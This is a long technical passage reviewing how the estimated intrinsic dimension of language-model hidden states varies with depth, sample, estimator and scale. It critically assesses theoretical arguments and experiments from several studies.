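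Below 2 billion parameters, an increase in the TwoNN peak with language model size is hard to detect. In Mabrok's results, making the model 6 to 12 times larger raised the peak from 19.2 to 20.2 in GPT-2, from 19.5 to 20.9 in OPT, and from 21.7 to 22.1 in Pythia. With 1,800 points, the standard error of each difference is about 0.7, even if every token is independent, and only the OPT increase reaches twice that. The larger models also have more layers (48 instead of 12 for GPT-2), which makes a high maximum more likely by chance.

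Joshi and colleagues report that the larger of their 28 models tend to reach peak ID earlier in the stack and finish with a lower ID. Other studies give this limited support. Mabrok's final-layer estimates are lower for the larger model in OPT (14.2 versus 15.4) and Pythia (14.1 versus 17.4) but higher in GPT-2 (14.7 versus 11.2). The two mixture-of-experts models peak at almost the same relative depth, and the larger one finishes with a slightly higher ID.

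Llama 2 70B is the largest language model named here, and its profile comes from a single preliminary experiment. The newest publicly released models among them are Gemma-2-9B, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen-2.5-14B, all from 2024. Baroni and colleagues say limited computing resources kept them from testing larger models. Wang and colleagues' models are newer, but were trained for their own experiments. They mention that two recent frontier models, MAI-Thinking-1 and Kimi K3, use similar expert layers. Profiles of such frontier models would be a much stronger test of whether the pattern holds at large scale.

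### Second peaks

Cheng and colleagues saw a second peak towards the end of all five models they studied. It is lower than the first in every model except OLMo, where the two are equally high. They did not analyse these late peaks further.

Baroni and colleagues found late peaks in OLMo-2, Pythia and Qwen-2.5, but listed none in Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B, which both groups tested. The later study used longer texts, only one corpus and a smaller scale, and any of these changes might have flattened a small bump. The groups may also have differed on how large a bump must be to count as a peak.

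The late peaks in OLMo and Pythia look more robust, because they appear in two versions of each model and with both estimators. However, the two mixture-of-experts models have no late peak, and in ESM-2 the estimate rises at the end without falling again. A late peak may also depend on the texts or on how the last vector was stored, so it doesn't establish a second stage of expansion.

Because the profiles vary in this way, "expansion followed by compression" describes the first peak well but not the whole profile. In Llama 2 70B, for example, the estimate rises and falls three times.

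### Differences between texts

The height of the peak depends on the corpus. In all five models that Cheng and colleagues studied, the peak is lower on Bookcorpus than on the Pile or WikiText, though it begins at nearly the same layer. The scale $k$ doesn't explain this difference in Pythia or OLMo, because Cheng and colleagues used $k = 32$ for all three corpora. They suggest that Bookcorpus is less like the models' training data, since it consists entirely of novels. Alternatively, short passages from novels may vary less among themselves than passages from a mixture of web pages, code and books.

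When the input sentences are very similar to each other, the profile can change in shape as well as height. Baroni and colleagues built thousands of sentences from templates to compare grammatical structures. In one set, the noun was the subject of the relative clause, as in "The politicians that were waiting advised the potters", and the profile had a clear peak at the same layers as for ordinary text. When they rearranged the sentences so that the noun was the object of the relative clause ("The potters that the politicians advised were waiting"), the profile had no clear peak at those layers.

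Another set contained ambiguous sentences, in which a clause could describe either of two people, along with unambiguous versions. The ID tended to fall with depth for both. Baroni and colleagues suspect this is because the last word could be a noun, an adverb or an adjective, whereas in the set that compared "and" with "that" it was always a verb in the same form. Each sample also had only 2,176 sentences, compared with 10,000 in the other sets. The usual hump is therefore a finding about varied natural text, and it may not appear for every collection of prompts.

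Joshi and colleagues found that adding more worked examples to multiple-choice prompts, a method called few-shot prompting, made the rise and fall of the ID steeper. This change comes entirely from the input, since the model's weights stay the same. Fine-tuning changes the weights and might reshape the profile differently. Diego Doimo and colleagues compared the two methods in 2024, but Joshi and colleagues describe that work as focused on how representations cluster by meaning and align with one another, rather than on trends in ID. A researcher could compare the effects on the profile directly by fine-tuning a model on the multiple-choice task and measuring it on the same questions, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

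## Whether a rising estimate means a rising dimension

The estimated ID usually rises over the early layers. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the true ID can't rise from one layer to the next. They reason that every layer is a Lipschitz map, which means it can stretch distances only by a limited factor, and that such a map can't raise the pointwise dimension. TwoNN, Levina–Bickel and GRIDE all estimate the pointwise dimension, so by this argument the rise in their estimates must reflect something else.

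If the true dimension never rises across layers, calling the estimates lower bounds doesn't explain why they rise. A bias that kept the layers in the right order would produce estimates that never rise either.

### Why a Lipschitz layer can't add dimensions

A map $f$ is Lipschitz if there is a finite constant $L$ such that $\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le L\|x - y\|$ for all $x$ and $y$. Multiplication by a matrix is Lipschitz because a matrix stretches vectors by at most a fixed factor. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is Lipschitz because it never moves two points farther apart. If a block has constant $L$, adding its output to its input gives a map with a constant of at most $1 + L$. A chain of Lipschitz maps is also Lipschitz, since the constants multiply.

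The proof compares the probability in a small ball before and after the layer. Let $P$ be the distribution of the points before the layer and $Q$ the distribution after it. The layer moves every point within distance $\rho$ of $x$ to somewhere within $L\rho$ of $f(x)$. The larger ball around $f(x)$ therefore holds at least as much probability as the original ball:

$$Q(B(f(x), L\rho)) \ge P(B(x, \rho)).$$

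Taking logarithms and dividing by $\log(L\rho)$, which is negative when $\rho$ is small, reverses the inequality:

$$\frac{\log Q(B(f(x), L\rho))}{\log (L\rho)} \le \frac{\log P(B(x, \rho))}{\log L + \log \rho}.$$

As $\rho$ shrinks to zero, $\log L$ becomes negligible next to $\log \rho$. The left side tends to the pointwise dimension at $f(x)$ and the right side to the pointwise dimension at $x$, so the dimension after the layer is no higher than the dimension before it.

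For example, a layer that stretches distances by at most a factor of 1,000 can stretch, bend and fold a thread, but it can't turn it into a sheet. The probability in a small ball on the thread is proportional to the ball's radius, and after the layer it is still at least a constant times the radius. On a sheet, it would be proportional to the radius squared, which falls below that bound once the radius is small enough.

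A continuous map that isn't Lipschitz can raise the dimension. Hilbert's space-filling curve maps a line segment onto a full square, and two points 0.0001 apart on the segment can end up roughly 0.01 apart in the square. The stretching factor grows without limit as the points get closer. Schulte and Rügamer also prove that maps satisfying the weaker bound $\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L\|x-y\|^\alpha$, with $\alpha \le 1$, can multiply the dimension by at most $1/\alpha$. For Hilbert's curve, $\alpha$ is one half, and the dimension doubles from 1 to 2.

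The result also holds if the data lie on several separate surfaces, because the pointwise dimension depends only on the data near each point. Schulte and Rügamer tested whether mixing different kinds of image caused the rise in estimated ID. In ResNet-34, a convolutional image classifier, the TwoNN estimates rose even when all the images came from a single ImageNet category.

### Where the argument applies

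The theorem still applies to attention, even though attention is not Lipschitz on unbounded inputs. Attention weights positions using dot products between vectors, and larger vectors can make those weights change more abruptly, so no single $L$ covers every possible input. But Schulte and Rügamer point out that attention is Lipschitz on bounded inputs, and the language models they tested (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B) bound these inputs by normalising the residual stream before each attention block. The proof also needs a finite $L$ only within a small ball around each point.

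Mixture-of-experts routers are another exception, because a tiny change in the input can switch a token to a different expert. But a router only divides the inputs into a finite number of regions, and the layer is Lipschitz within each. Routing can therefore cut a curve into pieces and move them apart, but the pieces are still one-dimensional.

Applying the theorem to last-token profiles raises a more serious problem. The theorem relates a cloud of points to the cloud that a layer produces from it. But a transformer layer computes the last-token representation from the previous layer's hidden states at every position, so the new last-token cloud is not a function of the old one alone, and its dimension can rise.

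Suppose every text has two tokens, described by numbers $a$ and $b$ that vary continuously and independently. Before attention, the last-token representation is $(b, 0)$, so the last-token cloud has dimension 1. If attention copies $a$ into the second coordinate, the representation becomes $(b, a)$ and the cloud has dimension 2. The pair of tokens already had dimension 2, so this increase is consistent with the theorem. Later layers can raise the dimension again if they bring in information that earlier layers did not. The theorem guarantees only that the last-token cloud's dimension never exceeds that of the full input sequences.

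Schulte and Rügamer note that the last position's state depends on earlier positions, but they still count the rise in last-token estimates as a contradiction. Because of that dependence, the Lipschitz argument alone does not make the rise a contradiction. The argument has the same gap for profiles that average over tokens, because the average after a layer is not a function of the average before it.

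The argument does apply to convolutional networks, where each point contains a layer's whole output. It also applies to one transformer experiment, in which Valeriani and colleagues kept every token's vector for the CIFAR-10 images. The profile had the same basic shape as when they averaged the vectors, but an early rise in it can't be a rise in pointwise dimension.

The estimators target the pointwise dimension only in the limit. Schulte and Rügamer show that TwoNN and Levina–Bickel converge to it as the number of points goes to infinity and the distances between neighbours shrink to zero. They assert the same for GRIDE without a separate derivation, although the reasoning for TwoNN should carry over at any fixed $k$. A sample of 10,000 texts may be far from that limit.

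### A finite vocabulary gives dimension zero

Schulte and Rügamer have a second result that doesn't depend on Lipschitz maps or on which token's vector the researcher keeps. A language model has a finite vocabulary and each text has a finite length, so all possible texts could in principle be numbered in one list. Each text gives one hidden state per layer and position, so the set of hidden states a layer can produce is countable.

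If a hidden state has positive probability $c$, every ball centered on it has probability at least $c$, however small its radius $r$. The pointwise dimension at that state is at most the limit of $\log c / \log r$ as $r$ goes to zero, which is zero because $\log c$ stays fixed while $\log r$ goes to minus infinity. Every layer of every language model therefore has ID zero in this strict sense.

This closes the gap in the Lipschitz argument for last-token profiles, because a true profile that is zero everywhere can't rise. It can't fall either, so neither the expansion zone nor the compression zone reflects a change in the true dimension. An ID estimate of 10 is therefore an overestimate rather than a lower bound.

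However, the result has very little bearing on the distances a researcher can measure. Suppose that a cloud of hidden states fills ten dimensions fairly evenly at ordinary distances and that each text has a probability of $10^{-30}$. The probability in a ball is proportional to the tenth power of its radius, so a ball a thousandth as wide as the cloud holds about $10^{-30}$, or one text. The cloud begins to look like separate dots only around that radius. With a sample of 10,000 texts, a point's nearest neighbour is typically about 0.4 times the cloud's radius away. Between these two distances, ten dimensions describes the spread of the texts well.

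Lee and colleagues accept that hidden states form a discrete set and that an underlying manifold does not strictly exist. They instead ask what dimension the points would have if they had come from a manifold. TwoNN can estimate this dimension because it needs only a list of points.

Digital images are also finite sets of numbers, but Schulte and Rügamer don't extend the result to them. They argue that light varies continuously, so rounding it to pixel values is just a technical approximation, whereas no smooth path connects one word to another. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes no difference to an estimator when the distances between nearest neighbours are much larger than the rounding.

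### Do token embeddings lie on a manifold?

A discrete set of points can look as though it came from a smooth surface. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests whether the vectors in a model's embedding matrix look this way. For each token, the paper counts how many other tokens lie within a radius $r$ and plots the logarithm of the count against $\log r$. On a $d$-dimensional manifold, the plot should be a straight line with slope $d$, provided $r$ is smaller than the manifold's reach. The paper rejects the manifold hypothesis at a token if the slope changes significantly.

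They also tested a looser model, which they call a fiber bundle. It allows extra variation at short range, such as noise around a surface, so the slope can fall as $r$ grows but can't rise.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens rejecting a manifold | Tokens rejecting a fiber bundle | Median dimension, smaller radius | Median dimension, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 389 | 14 |
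| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 4096 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

The number of tokens for which the test rejects a manifold is close to what chance would produce. At Robinson and colleagues' significance level of 0.001, testing every token without correcting for the number of tests would give about 50, 32, 32 and 50 false rejections. They state that their p-values account for multiple testing, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but the counts alone are not strong evidence. The smallest p-values are more convincing because they range from about $5 \times 10^{-9}$ to $3 \times 10^{-7}$, low enough to survive a correction for every token in the vocabulary.

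The variation in local dimension is another argument against a single manifold. In GPT-2, a quarter of the tokens had a dimension of 20 or less at the smaller radius, and a quarter had 531 or more. Some of this spread may come from error in fitting the slopes. In Llemma, the median and both quartiles are exactly 4096, the number of coordinates, so the estimates appear to be capped at that value.

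Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that when the test rejects, the tokens may still lie on a manifold that bends too sharply for it. The test's largest radius depends on an estimate of the reach, which they made by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens.

Their experiments cover only the embeddings, before any layer has processed them. Mabrok accepts their result and hypothesizes that hidden states lie on a smooth manifold from layer 1 onwards. Mabrok cites low ID estimates as confirmation, but TwoNN can also give low estimates for points that don't lie on a manifold.

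A theorem by Robinson and colleagues implies that, for generic transformers, irregularities in the space of input sequences persist into the model's output if one collects enough output tokens. Using the median dimensions at the smaller radius, they calculate that 97 tokens are enough for Mistral and 217 for Pythia. The theorem is about many output tokens taken together, so it doesn't determine the shape of the last-token cloud at any one layer.

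In the table, the Mistral embeddings have a median dimension of 48 at one range of distances and 6 at another, even though the vectors are the same.

### Dimension at a finite scale

The best reply to Schulte and Rügamer is that the limit of radius zero is not what researchers want to measure. They want to know how many directions the texts vary in at the distances that separate them. This quantity is the slope of the log–log plot at a particular radius:

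$$d(x, r) = \frac{\partial \log P(B(x,r))}{\partial \log r}.$$

For a point on the midline of a long strip, the slope is 2 as long as the ball fits inside the strip. It falls to 1.36 when the radius is 0.6 times the strip's width, to 1.09 when the two are equal, and to 1.02 when the radius is twice the width. Whether the strip counts as one- or two-dimensional therefore depends on how its width compares with the radius.

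A layer can raise the TwoNN estimate without raising the pointwise dimension. Suppose a thousand points are spread evenly over a strip of length 1 and width 0.00001. Nearest neighbours are typically about 0.0005 apart, which is 50 times the strip's width, so TwoNN estimates a dimension of about 1. A layer then multiplies the width by 100,000 and leaves the length unchanged. The strip becomes a unit square, and TwoNN estimates a dimension of about 2. This layer is Lipschitz, with $L = 100{,}000$, and the pointwise dimension is 2 before and after it. The estimate rises because the variation across the strip, which was too small to affect which points were neighbours, is now as large as the variation along it.

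A rising profile may mean the same thing in a transformer. A property of the texts may barely affect the early hidden states until a layer enlarges its effect to roughly the scale of the distances between neighbours. This is a real change in the geometry, and the Lipschitz theorem doesn't rule it out. Researchers who use GRIDE at $k = 32$ to avoid short-range noise have already chosen not to measure dimension in the limit of small distances.

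On this view, a layer's ID depends on the distance at which it is measured, which in turn depends on the number of texts. With ten million points on the original strip, neighbours would be close enough together for TwoNN to give an estimate near 2. A profile should therefore include its sample size and the neighbour distances at each layer, since using the same $k$ throughout doesn't fix those distances relative to the width of the cloud.

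Schulte and Rügamer suggest that, at a minimum, future estimators should give estimates that do not rise across the layers of a Lipschitz network. This requirement makes sense for estimators of pointwise dimension but is wrong for estimators of dimension at a finite scale, because an estimator that met it could not go from 1 to 2 when the strip widens.

On the finite-scale reading, a rising estimate can be informative, but any particular rise may come from the layer changing the biases caused by edges, uneven density and curvature.

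### What moves the neighbour ratio

The TwoNN estimate depends only on the ratio of each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. If those distances are 10 and 11, the ratio is 1.10. Doubling both to 20 and 22 leaves the ratio at 1.10, but adding 10 to both gives 20 and 21, which lowers it to 1.05. If every point had these ratios, the maximum-likelihood estimate would stay at 10.5 after the doubling and rise to 20.5 after the addition.

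Schulte and Rügamer found something like the second case. They took the last-token representations of 10,000 WikiText prompts in their three language models and averaged the distances to the 1st, 2nd, 4th and more distant neighbours, up to the 64th. All the distances grew with depth. In the early layers they grew by similar amounts, so the ratios moved towards 1 and the estimates rose. In later layers, the distances to farther neighbours seemed to grow slightly faster, and the estimates fell a little.

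A similar increase in every distance describes what happens, but it isn't an alternative to a rise in dimension, because the estimators are calculated from these same distances. We would also expect such an increase if a layer added variation in many new directions. Suppose a layer's updates are at right angles to the existing vectors, and the updates for any two texts are about 17.3 apart. By Pythagoras's theorem, distances of 10 and 11 between texts become 20 and 20.5, and the ratio falls from 1.10 to 1.026. The updates for many texts can all be nearly the same distance apart only if they vary in many directions. In a plane, no more than three points can all be the same distance apart.

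The average norm (length) of the hidden states also grew with depth, in a pattern close to that of the neighbour distances. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that this growth very likely drives the neighbour distances apart and so produces the ID pattern. But growth in norms can't explain a rise in ID by itself, because doubling every vector's length leaves the ratios unchanged. Their results for convolutional networks also show this, since the estimated ID rose in the early layers even though the norms tended to decrease with depth.

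They also measured cosine similarity between pairs of prompts, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia, and it changed little from layer to layer. So the prompts' vectors don't simply turn towards right angles with one another as they pass through the model. But directions could still change among close neighbours, because few of the pairs in the average are close neighbours. The average can also be high just because all the vectors share a large common component, which has no effect on the distances between them.

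### Comparing ID with the spread of variance

The measure that best matched the ID profiles was the von Neumann entropy. To calculate it, Schulte and Rügamer subtract the mean vector and find the share $p_i$ of the total variance that lies along each principal component. The entropy is then

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

If the variance is spread equally over ten directions, $S = \log 10$. In general, $e^S$ can be read as an effective number of directions. It is 2 when two directions share the variance equally, but only 1.06 when one of them has 99% of it.

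In all three language models, the entropy rose strongly in the early layers and fell later, much like the GRIDE estimates. The two measures also had similar profiles in vision transformers and convolutional networks. Schulte and Rügamer therefore propose reading an ID profile as a record of how variance is spread over linear directions. Entropy has the advantage that a Lipschitz layer can raise it without contradiction, by enlarging directions that had little variance.

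They judged the match from plots with a separate vertical axis for each measure, and they do not report a correlation coefficient. Even a high correlation would be limited evidence, because any two smooth curves that rise and then fall at about the same depth will correlate.

The two measures can also disagree by any amount. A thousand points on a strip of length 1 and width 0.1 give a TwoNN estimate close to 2, because neighbours are much closer together than the strip is wide. But nearly all the variance lies along the length, so $e^S$ is about 1.06. The closed curve described earlier, with 1,000 uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, has an ID of 1 and an $e^S$ of 1,000. There is some evidence that the measures disagree in real models too.

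Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, compared linear and nonlinear dimension in the attention heads of vision transformers. (An attention block runs several heads in parallel and adds their outputs to the residual stream.) Across 80,000 ImageNet images and five kinds of model, including CLIP and DINOv2, the average TwoNN estimate rose in the first half of the layers and fell towards the end, while the number of principal components needed for 99% of the variance rose throughout. The first component's share of the variance dropped from about 50% in the early layers to about 10% in the late ones.

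In the later layers of these models, the variance became more spread out while the estimated ID fell, the opposite of what the variance reading predicts. But the two results are compatible, because Basile and colleagues measured the outputs of separate heads, while Schulte and Rügamer measured the residual stream. A comparison on the same vectors would be more informative.

Lee and colleagues measured both ID and PCA dimension on the same vectors, in the residual stream of language models. On sentences from an artificial grammar, ID stayed flat as Pythia models became wider. On natural text from the Pile, ID rose with width, though far more slowly than PCA dimension. Their fitted lines gain 0.81 principal components and 0.0017 units of ID for each extra coordinate. Lee and colleagues describe the ID slope as near zero, although it is statistically significant. Pythia's width goes from 128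 coordinates in the smallest model to 5,120 in the largest, so the slopes imply an increase of about 4,050 components and about 8.5 units of ID, which is substantial for an ID of the order of ten.

Shuffling the words of each sentence separated the two measures more clearly, lowering the ID and raising the PCA dimension in nearly all the Pythia models, as well as in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. If the ID measured only how many linear directions the texts' activations spanned, the two should have moved together.

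This is evidence against a simple variance reading, but it doesn't directly test the entropy, because the 99% cut-off gives much more weight to directions with little variance than the entropy does. If one direction has 90% of the variance and the rest is spread equally over 1,000 others, PCA keeps 901 components, but $e^S$ is only 2.8. If the variance is instead spread equally over 100 directions, PCA keeps 99 components and $e^S$ is 100. The PCA dimension can therefore rise while the entropy falls, so shuffling could in principle lower both the ID and the entropy.

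Lee and colleagues also calculated the participation ratio, $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$. Like $e^S$, it is an effective number of directions that depends mostly on the largest components. They set it aside because it gave lower values than TwoNN on unshuffled text, and the number of linear directions that contain a surface can't be smaller than the surface's dimension. But an effective number can be smaller, as it is for the two-dimensional strip of width 0.1, whose participation ratio is 1.02.

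A few coordinates with very large values can distort all of these linear measures. In Pythia-160m, such coordinates reduced the PCA dimension of shuffled text to below 50 in the middle layers, making the model an outlier in the comparison. A change in entropy could have the same cause, so a researcher should check whether the change remains after removing the coordinates with the largest variance.

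The grammar experiment also shows why the estimated ID does not count independent choices. Each sentence had 12 variable positions, with 50 possible words for each. Lee and colleagues chose every word independently in one version and tied the words together in groups of four in another, leaving three independent choices. The estimated ID was higher with 12 choices than with three, but by about 25 rather than 9. A choice among 50 words is not a single continuous coordinate, and the 50 resulting vectors can differ in many directions.

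On this evidence, the spread of variance is a plausible explanation for the early rise in the residual stream, but ID does not track that spread in general. A test could separate the two by keeping the same number of leading principal components at every layer and rescaling them to equal variance before running TwoNN. The entropy would then be the same at every layer, so changes in how variance is spread over those components could not explain any remaining hump.

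## How the choice of texts, tokens and distances changes the profile

The same model's ID profile can change considerably with the collection of texts. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compares texts that end in a noun with texts that end in a preposition. With 10,000 texts of each kind, the noun texts had a much higher ID at nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B. However, the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different final words, while the preposition sample contained only about 43. With 25 final words from each class and 400 texts per word, the preposition texts had the higher ID, so the first comparison doesn't show that nouns have richer meanings.

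### Local and global regimes

Osman and colleagues studied this effect by varying the number of distinct final words and keeping everything else fixed. Each text was a passage from WikiText with three complete sentences and a fourth that stopped at a chosen noun, so the last-token representation belonged to that noun. They built eleven sets of 10,000 texts, ranging from one noun in 10,000 contexts to 10,000 nouns in one context each. They ran the sets through eight models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and estimated the ID with GRIDE at six scales, from $k = 8$ to $k = 256$.

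At each scale, the sets with few nouns had a low ID throughout the network, and the sets with many nouns had a high ID. Within the low-ID group, ID rose as the number of nouns fell, whereas in the high-ID group it rose with the number of nouns, then levelled off.

Counting neighbours explains where the change occurs. Suppose that $n$ nouns share $N$ texts equally, so each noun ends $m = N/n$ of them, and that texts ending in the same noun are always closer together than texts ending in different nouns. Each text then has $m - 1$ neighbours with the same final word, and all its other neighbours are farther away. GRIDE compares the distances to the $k$-th and $2k$-th neighbours, which leaves three possibilities:

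- If $2k < m$, both neighbours end in the same word as the text. In this local regime, the estimate describes how one word's hidden state varies with its context.
- If $k \ge m$, both neighbours end in other words. In this global regime, the estimate describes how different words are arranged relative to one another.
- If $k < m \le 2k$, only the nearer neighbour ends in the same word, so the ratio mixes the two kinds of distance.

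The transition therefore begins when $m = 2k$, or

$$n = \frac{N}{2k},$$

and ends at $n = N/k$. (Osman and colleagues write the starting point as $N/k$ because their $k$ is the farther neighbour.) For 10,000 texts, the formula gives these ranges:

| $k$ | Farther neighbour | Number of nouns in the mixed range | Tested set in that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16th | 625 to 1,249 | 1,000 nouns |
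| 16 | 32nd | 313 to 624 | 500 nouns |
| 32 | 64th | 157 to 312 | 250 nouns |
| 64 | 128th | 79 to 156 | 100 nouns |
| 128 | 256th | 40 to 78 | 50 nouns |
| 256 | 512th | 20 to 39 | 25 nouns |

At every scale, exactly one of the eleven sets falls in the mixed range. Its curve starts near the low group in the early layers and joins the high group by the end. When Osman and colleagues plotted ID against $2k/m$, the six scales gave nearly the same curve at layers 5, 21 and 30 of Qwen3-8B, with more scatter at the final layer. The transition also appeared at the predicted place in the other seven models, with the Levina–Bickel estimator, and with a mixture of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. All the texts came from English Wikipedia, so other languages and genres are untested.

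To check the assumption that texts ending in the same word are closest together, they also calculated the fraction of each text's $m - 1$ nearest neighbours that ended in the same word. This fraction stayed close to 1 in the early and middle layers. By the last layers it had fallen to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the sets with the most nouns, which is still about a thousand times what chance would give.

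The first comparison of nouns and prepositions, at $k = 64$, mixed global and local estimates. Most nouns were the last word in only a few texts, so their estimate was global. The prepositions averaged more than 200 texts each, so many of their neighbourhoods contained a single word. With 400 texts per word, both classes were in the local regime, and the higher ID of prepositions means that a typical preposition's hidden state varies with context in more directions than a typical noun's. The 400-text comparison doesn't show which class has the higher ID in the global regime.

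Osman and colleagues suggest that fewer nouns give a higher ID in the local regime because more texts per noun reveal more of each noun's variation. Edge effects may be a simpler explanation. With 100 nouns and $k = 32$, a text's 64 nearest neighbours are nearly two-thirds of the other texts for its noun, so most neighbourhoods reach the edge of that noun's cloud, which lowers the estimate. With one noun, they are less than 1% of the cloud. The estimates could therefore differ even if every noun's cloud had the same dimension.

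### What this implies for TwoNN

For TwoNN, $k = 1$, so the formula puts the start of the transition at 5,000 nouns for 10,000 texts. A word that ends at least three texts would be in the local regime, a word that ends two would be mixed, and a word that ends only one would be global. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment used no neighbours closer than the 8th and 16th. The same-word check gives it some support, because in the set with 5,000 nouns, each text's only possible same-word neighbour was nearly always its closest neighbour in the early and middle layers.

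Word frequencies vary in ordinary text, so one sample can contain all three cases. A few common words end a large share of randomly cut English texts, so most TwoNN ratios in a last-token profile probably come from texts with the same final word. At $k = 32$, only words that end more than 64 texts would be in the local regime. TwoNN and GRIDE can then disagree because they use different kinds of neighbours, even without noise in the hidden states.

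The mixture can also change with depth. In the late layers, a smaller fraction of neighbours come from the same word, which, judging by these experiments, raises the estimate. This change therefore couldn't produce the late compression and would tend to hide some of it.

### The central peak and the late peak

Osman and colleagues found a central peak in both regimes, and its shape was fairly stable across scales and vocabulary sizes. This is good evidence that the number of different final words does not cause the usual peak. The peak's height still depends on that number, so a difference in height between two corpora may only mean that one has a larger vocabulary.

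They also found a second, sharper peak in the late layers of the mixed sets, which they consider an artefact. In the early layers, a text's $k$-th neighbour ends in the same word and is close, while its $2k$-th neighbour ends in another word and is much farther away. The ratio of these distances is large, so the estimate is low. Once the word clusters begin to overlap, both neighbours increasingly end in other words, the ratio falls and the estimate jumps.

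The late peaks that Cheng and colleagues and Baroni and colleagues saw in ordinary text could have the same cause, because some words will always fall in the mixed range, but no one has shown that they do. One could test this by removing every text whose final word ends between $k + 1$ and $2k$ texts (exactly two for TwoNN) and checking whether the late peak remains.

Another option is to end every text with the same token. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, used sets of 1,000 WikiText sequences that all ended in a full stop, and compared that final token with the fourth token from the end, which varied. They measured the participation ratio instead of TwoNN and subtracted the value for shuffled text. The result for identical tokens rose and fell in the early layers and then levelled off, while the profiles for varied tokens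 were broader and often had several peaks. This fits the idea that some peaks come from the variety of tokens, but a linear measure on a small sample can't confirm it for TwoNN.

### Identical vectors at the embedding layer

Before the first block, a token's vector depends only on the token and, in models such as GPT-2 and OPT, its position. Models such as Llama add no position embedding at this stage, so all texts that end in "the" have exactly the same last-token vector at the embedding layer. If every text ends in a full stop, all the last-token vectors there coincide.

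A text with an exact copy has $r_1 = 0$. If there is only one copy, the neighbour ratio is infinite, and if there are more, it is zero divided by zero. In practice, rounding can turn a zero distance into a tiny positive one and make the ratio enormous. Suppose a tenth of the ratios are 10,000 and the logarithms of the rest average 0.1, as expected in ten dimensions. The average logarithm over all the ratios is then about 1.01, and the estimate falls from 10 to about 1. Wang and colleagues' estimate of 0.19 for their embeddings may have a similar cause.

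Copies can also push the estimate up. If a text's two nearest neighbours are copies of each other, they are the same distance away, so the ratio of their distances is 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the text adds nothing to the sum in the TwoNN formula but still counts as a point. If half of all ratios are 1, the estimate doubles.

Denti's package avoids both problems by removing duplicates, but some studies drop the affected ratios instead. Quemy (2026) excludes ties and zero distances in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) discards the largest 10% of ratios, which also removes the enormous ones if fewer than a tenth of the points have them.

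Removing duplicates makes the calculation possible, but it also changes the point cloud. Ten thousand texts might leave only two or three thousand distinct vectors at the embedding layer, one for each distinct final token. After the first layer, texts with the same final token have different vectors because their contexts differ, so all 10,000 points are kept. The change in estimated dimension between these two layers therefore comes partly from comparing a set of tokens with a set of texts. This is another reason to leave the embedding layer out of the profile.

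Two identical texts have the same hidden state at every layer. A researcher should remove duplicates before running the model.

### Clouds of tokens from one text

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) calculated a separate profile for each text, using its tokens as the points. They used the first 1,024 tokens of each of 2,244 texts from the Pile and estimated the ID in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, mainly with GRIDE at $k = 2$. These profiles also peak in the early to middle layers, with an ID on the order of ten.

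In these clouds, the more a text is shuffled, the higher its peak becomes. Viswanathan and colleagues showed this by cutting each text into blocks and shuffling them, using smaller and smaller blocks until they were shuffling single tokens. In clouds with one last token per text, Cheng and colleagues had found that shuffling lowers the ID instead, and Viswanathan and colleagues reproduced that result on their own corpus with 20-token sequences.

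Replacing words with random ones also raises the ID within a text, as shuffling does. In another experiment, between 10% and 100% of the words in WikiText passages were replaced this way, and the rest were kept in order. The average ID rose as more words were replaced, and the increase was already clear at 10%.

Their explanation for the opposite effects of shuffling is incomplete. They argue that tokens in an ordered text share meaning, which lowers the ID within that text, but that shuffling lowers the ID across many texts because the last tokens then share less meaning. Shared meaning can't explain both results unless it affects the two kinds of cloud differently. One possible difference is that an ordered text repeats whole phrases, whose tokens have similar hidden states each time, and shuffling breaks up these phrases.

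Prediction loss also relates to ID differently than it does for last-token clouds. Viswanathan and colleagues measured each text's average surprisal, the mean negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token. Texts with higher surprisal had a higher ID in all four models. The table compares their rank correlations with earlier results for last-token clouds.

| Points in the cloud | Models | Estimator | Correlation of ID with loss | p-value |
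|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last tokens of many texts | OPT-6.7B | Expected simplex skewness | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Last tokens of many texts | OPT-6.7B | TwoNN | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| Last tokens of many texts | Several | GRIDE at a larger scale | −0.46 | 0.09 |
| Tokens of one text | OPT-6.7B | TwoNN | 0.69 | below 0.01 |
| Tokens of one text | OPT-6.7B | GRIDE, $k = 4$ | 0.73 | below 0.01 |

Expected simplex skewness estimates dimension from the shapes formed by neighbouring points. Within texts, the correlation is clearly positive. For last-token clouds, the sign depends on the estimator and scale, and the only negative value is not significant at the 5% level. The opposite sign is therefore well supported for shuffling but not for loss. The correlations are also taken over different units, single texts for the within-text correlation and whole corpora for last-token clouds.

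Tokens from one text are not independent points, because attention computes each hidden state partly from those before it and adjacent tokens share nearly all their context. Schulte and Rügamer note that the cosine similarity between tokens of the same text rises with depth in Llama, unlike the similarity between last tokens of different texts. They expect this difference because the model updates the tokens of one text jointly.

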